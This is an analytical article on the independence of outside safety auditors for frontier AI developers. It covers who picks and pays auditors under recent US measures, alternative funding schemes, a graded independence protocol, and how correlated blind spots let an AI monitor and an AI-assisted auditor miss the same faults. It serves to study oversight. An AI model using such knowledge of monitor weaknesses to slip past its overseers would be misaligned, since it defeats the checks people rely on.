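Donors' beliefs, as well as their investments, may influence an evaluator. Many people who fund research into AI risk think advanced AI is dangerous, and an evaluator that wants their support might be tempted to exaggerate the danger. METR's record offers some evidence against this, since it has reached conclusions that were not especially alarming. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

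### Who chooses under the new laws

None of the recent American measures follows the Gujarat model of assigning an auditor to each company. The table shows who chooses the auditor, who pays, what counts as independence and whether the audit covers training data. A dash marks a point that the measure or its published descriptions do not specify.

| Measure | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What independence means | Training data |
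|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer, but pay cannot depend on the result | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Its origin is outside the audit |
| California AB 1405 | The company under audit | The company, at a reasonable rate | No job negotiations during the audit; a 12-month gap for recent staff in the area under audit | Only where another state law makes it relevant |
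| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | The developer, from private bodies approved by the Attorney General | – | Approval takes account of a body's independence from the AI industry | – |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The developer, in OpenAI's case | – | – | – |

Illinois has the clearest duty, because its largest developers must have an audit. But a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the following year. Regulators or courts may also have to decide how the ban on financial interests applies to firms like Accenture, because a joint business group with a developer is not a shareholding but might still give the two companies a financial interest in each other.

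California's AB 1405 is more specific about jobs, but its ban on job negotiations would end when the audit does. Its 12-month gap also does not stop an auditor from using former employees of other developers. An audit under AB 1405 could examine how a company prepared the training-data summary that California requires, but a full lineage audit would involve much more.

Under SB 813 as introduced, the Attorney General would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would give developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. The state could reject a certifier that was too close to the industry. But developers might look for the most lenient approved certifier, since the legal protection would be the same whichever one they used.

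The White House Accord is voluntary. OpenAI cites it as a reason for its four embedded assessments, according to ITPro, but chose all four organisations itself. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts have criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic for choosing their own assessors.

Europe's voluntary code for general-purpose AI also depends on developers' choices. Brundage and colleagues explain that it requires companies that sign it to have independent external evaluations, to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. The exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help end the shortage.

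### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may become biased, consciously or not, toward approving whatever it gives them. They discuss several other sources of funding but don't recommend any one of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Conflict or weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
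| The audited company | Quick to arrange; the company bears the cost | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| A pooled levy on developers | No single company controls the money | Large developers may influence whoever runs the pool |
| A public body | Can combine funding with a legal right of access | Political pressure; budgets can change |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care mainly about losses they have to cover |
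| Business customers | They want to know whether the product works safely | Each can wait for another customer to pay |
| Philanthropy | No commercial client to please | Donors' investments and convictions; limited money |

A small levy would be enough. At a rate of 0.1%, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay $50 million a year. Two such developers would contribute somewhat more than the UK AI Security Institute's reported annual funding of £66 million. The fund could pay auditors a fixed rate, so a developer could not reward a favourable report with a larger fee.

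Whoever administers the levy should also choose the auditors. If developers pay into a common fund but each still picks its own auditor, an auditor that wants more work has to please them. If the fund instead assigns auditors from an approved list, an auditor can write a harsh report on one developer without losing its next assignment. This would follow the Gujarat trial, which changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them.

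Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers would be natural clients for accurate audits because they profit from measuring risk correctly. This incentive works best for ordinary losses. If an insurer's policy pays out at most $500 million, an accident that causes $50 billion of damage costs it no more than one that causes $500 million. The insurer therefore has little financial reason to pay for a study of how likely the larger accident is. Insurers have also asked governments to settle whether they can exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no need to audit it. Two of the paper's co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if insurers paid for audits, though Brundage and colleagues present this as one option among several.

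The case for public funding is stronger when the people who would be harmed are neither customers nor shareholders. But a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed may not be a neutral client either. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence.

They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. A non-profit body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who didn't meet them. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an easy audit. Such a body could serve some of the same purpose as Gujarat's spot-checks, even while companies still paid their auditors.

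### Independence and undisclosed lineage

An auditor can be free of financial ties and still miss the same faults as the company. This is more likely now that auditors use AI to read logs and grade answers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales:

- *P*, for who controls and pays the auditor. Self-review scores lowest. A separate organisation paid by the audited company comes next to the top, and one appointed and paid by someone else, with enforceable access rights, scores highest.
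- *S*, for how far the auditor's AI tools and the audited system share components, including model families and training data.
- *E*, for how well the evidence resists tampering or fabrication.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

*g* = min(*P*, *S*, *E*)

An audit that scores 3 for control, 0 for shared components and 2 for evidence therefore gets 0 overall. Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the protocol for AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision, but the reasoning also applies to an auditor that uses AI to examine a developer's records.

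To see why shared components matter, suppose a developer's monitor and an auditor's AI each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and their misses have correlation *ρ*. The chance that both miss a given fault is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each misses 20% and their misses are unrelated, both miss 4%. At a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 12%, and at 1 it is the full 20%, so the auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors with the same blind spots helps less than one might expect. The number of independent opinions that *n* equally correlated auditors provide is

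*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

At a correlation of 0.5 between auditors, the effective number of independent auditors stays below two, however many take part. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes, so using tools from different companies may not be enough to make auditors independent.

Data lineage affects the auditor's independence. An auditor might use another company's model that learned partly from Claude's answers and could share some of Claude's faults. The auditor cannot rule this out if either company withholds the model's lineage. Under the protocol's principle that "unknown is not independent", the audit gets no credit for independence that nobody has shown. A developer that wants a high grade would therefore have a reason to disclose lineage, at least to the auditor.

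A study can score well on financial independence but poorly on shared components. METR was not paid for its study of research speed at Anthropic, but the study made some use of Anthropic's own models. If METR had relied on Claude to judge evidence about Claude, that part of the work would have scored poorly on shared components. Having a person repeat an important check can fix this, because a person does not share the model's components.

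The control scale is less helpful for comparing METR with Accenture, because it would put both one grade below the top although their incentives differ a good deal. METR is a non-profit that takes no fee, but it misses the top grade because Anthropic chose it and no law guarantees its access. Accenture is a separate organisation, but Anthropic pays it and is its business partner. Readers would need the list of financial ties beside the grade.

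Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure is an illustration, because they assumed two of the main inputs rather than measuring them, including the share of a same-family auditor's misses that come from shared causes (90%). They also acknowledge that a high grade would not make a badly designed audit useful.

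### The shortage of evaluators

One practical objection to strict independence rules is that very few people are both expert and disinterested. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of the leading models. They estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart had substantially fewer resources.

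Those figures have probably changed, but they show how much of the field one project can occupy. METR's six people at Anthropic would be 12% to 29% of METR's January staff, and Apollo's six at OpenAI would be 30% to 40% of Apollo's. A public body that assigned evaluators at random would have few to choose from and would have to exclude those already working for the developer or committed elsewhere.

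Excluding everyone with industry experience would make the shortage worse, since developers employ many of the people who know how large training runs work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract work to specialists. A team could then take technical advice from someone with industry ties while leaving the conclusions to people without them. The team would have to name those ties in its report and record any disagreement.

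Hiring more auditors will not help much if they have a reason to overlook what they find. Gujarat had enough auditors to report on its plants, but they reported 7% of the plants as over a limit that 59% exceeded. Accenture's defenders do have a reasonable argument about scale. If the two companies invest $1 billion each over five years, that comes to $400 million a year, several times the UK institute's reported budget. A large firm with a conflict of interest might find faults that a disinterested team of six never has time to look for.

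A small independent team could keep a larger, less independent one honest by checking a random sample of its work. Suppose Accenture reports 40 safety figures and four are false. If a second team recomputes ten at random, it has about a 70% chance of catching at least one false figure. The developer would have to keep the original checkpoints, test questions and harness for all 40, because the team might select any of them. To detect a test that Accenture left out of its report, the second team would also need the list of planned tests that Accenture agreed to before it saw any results.
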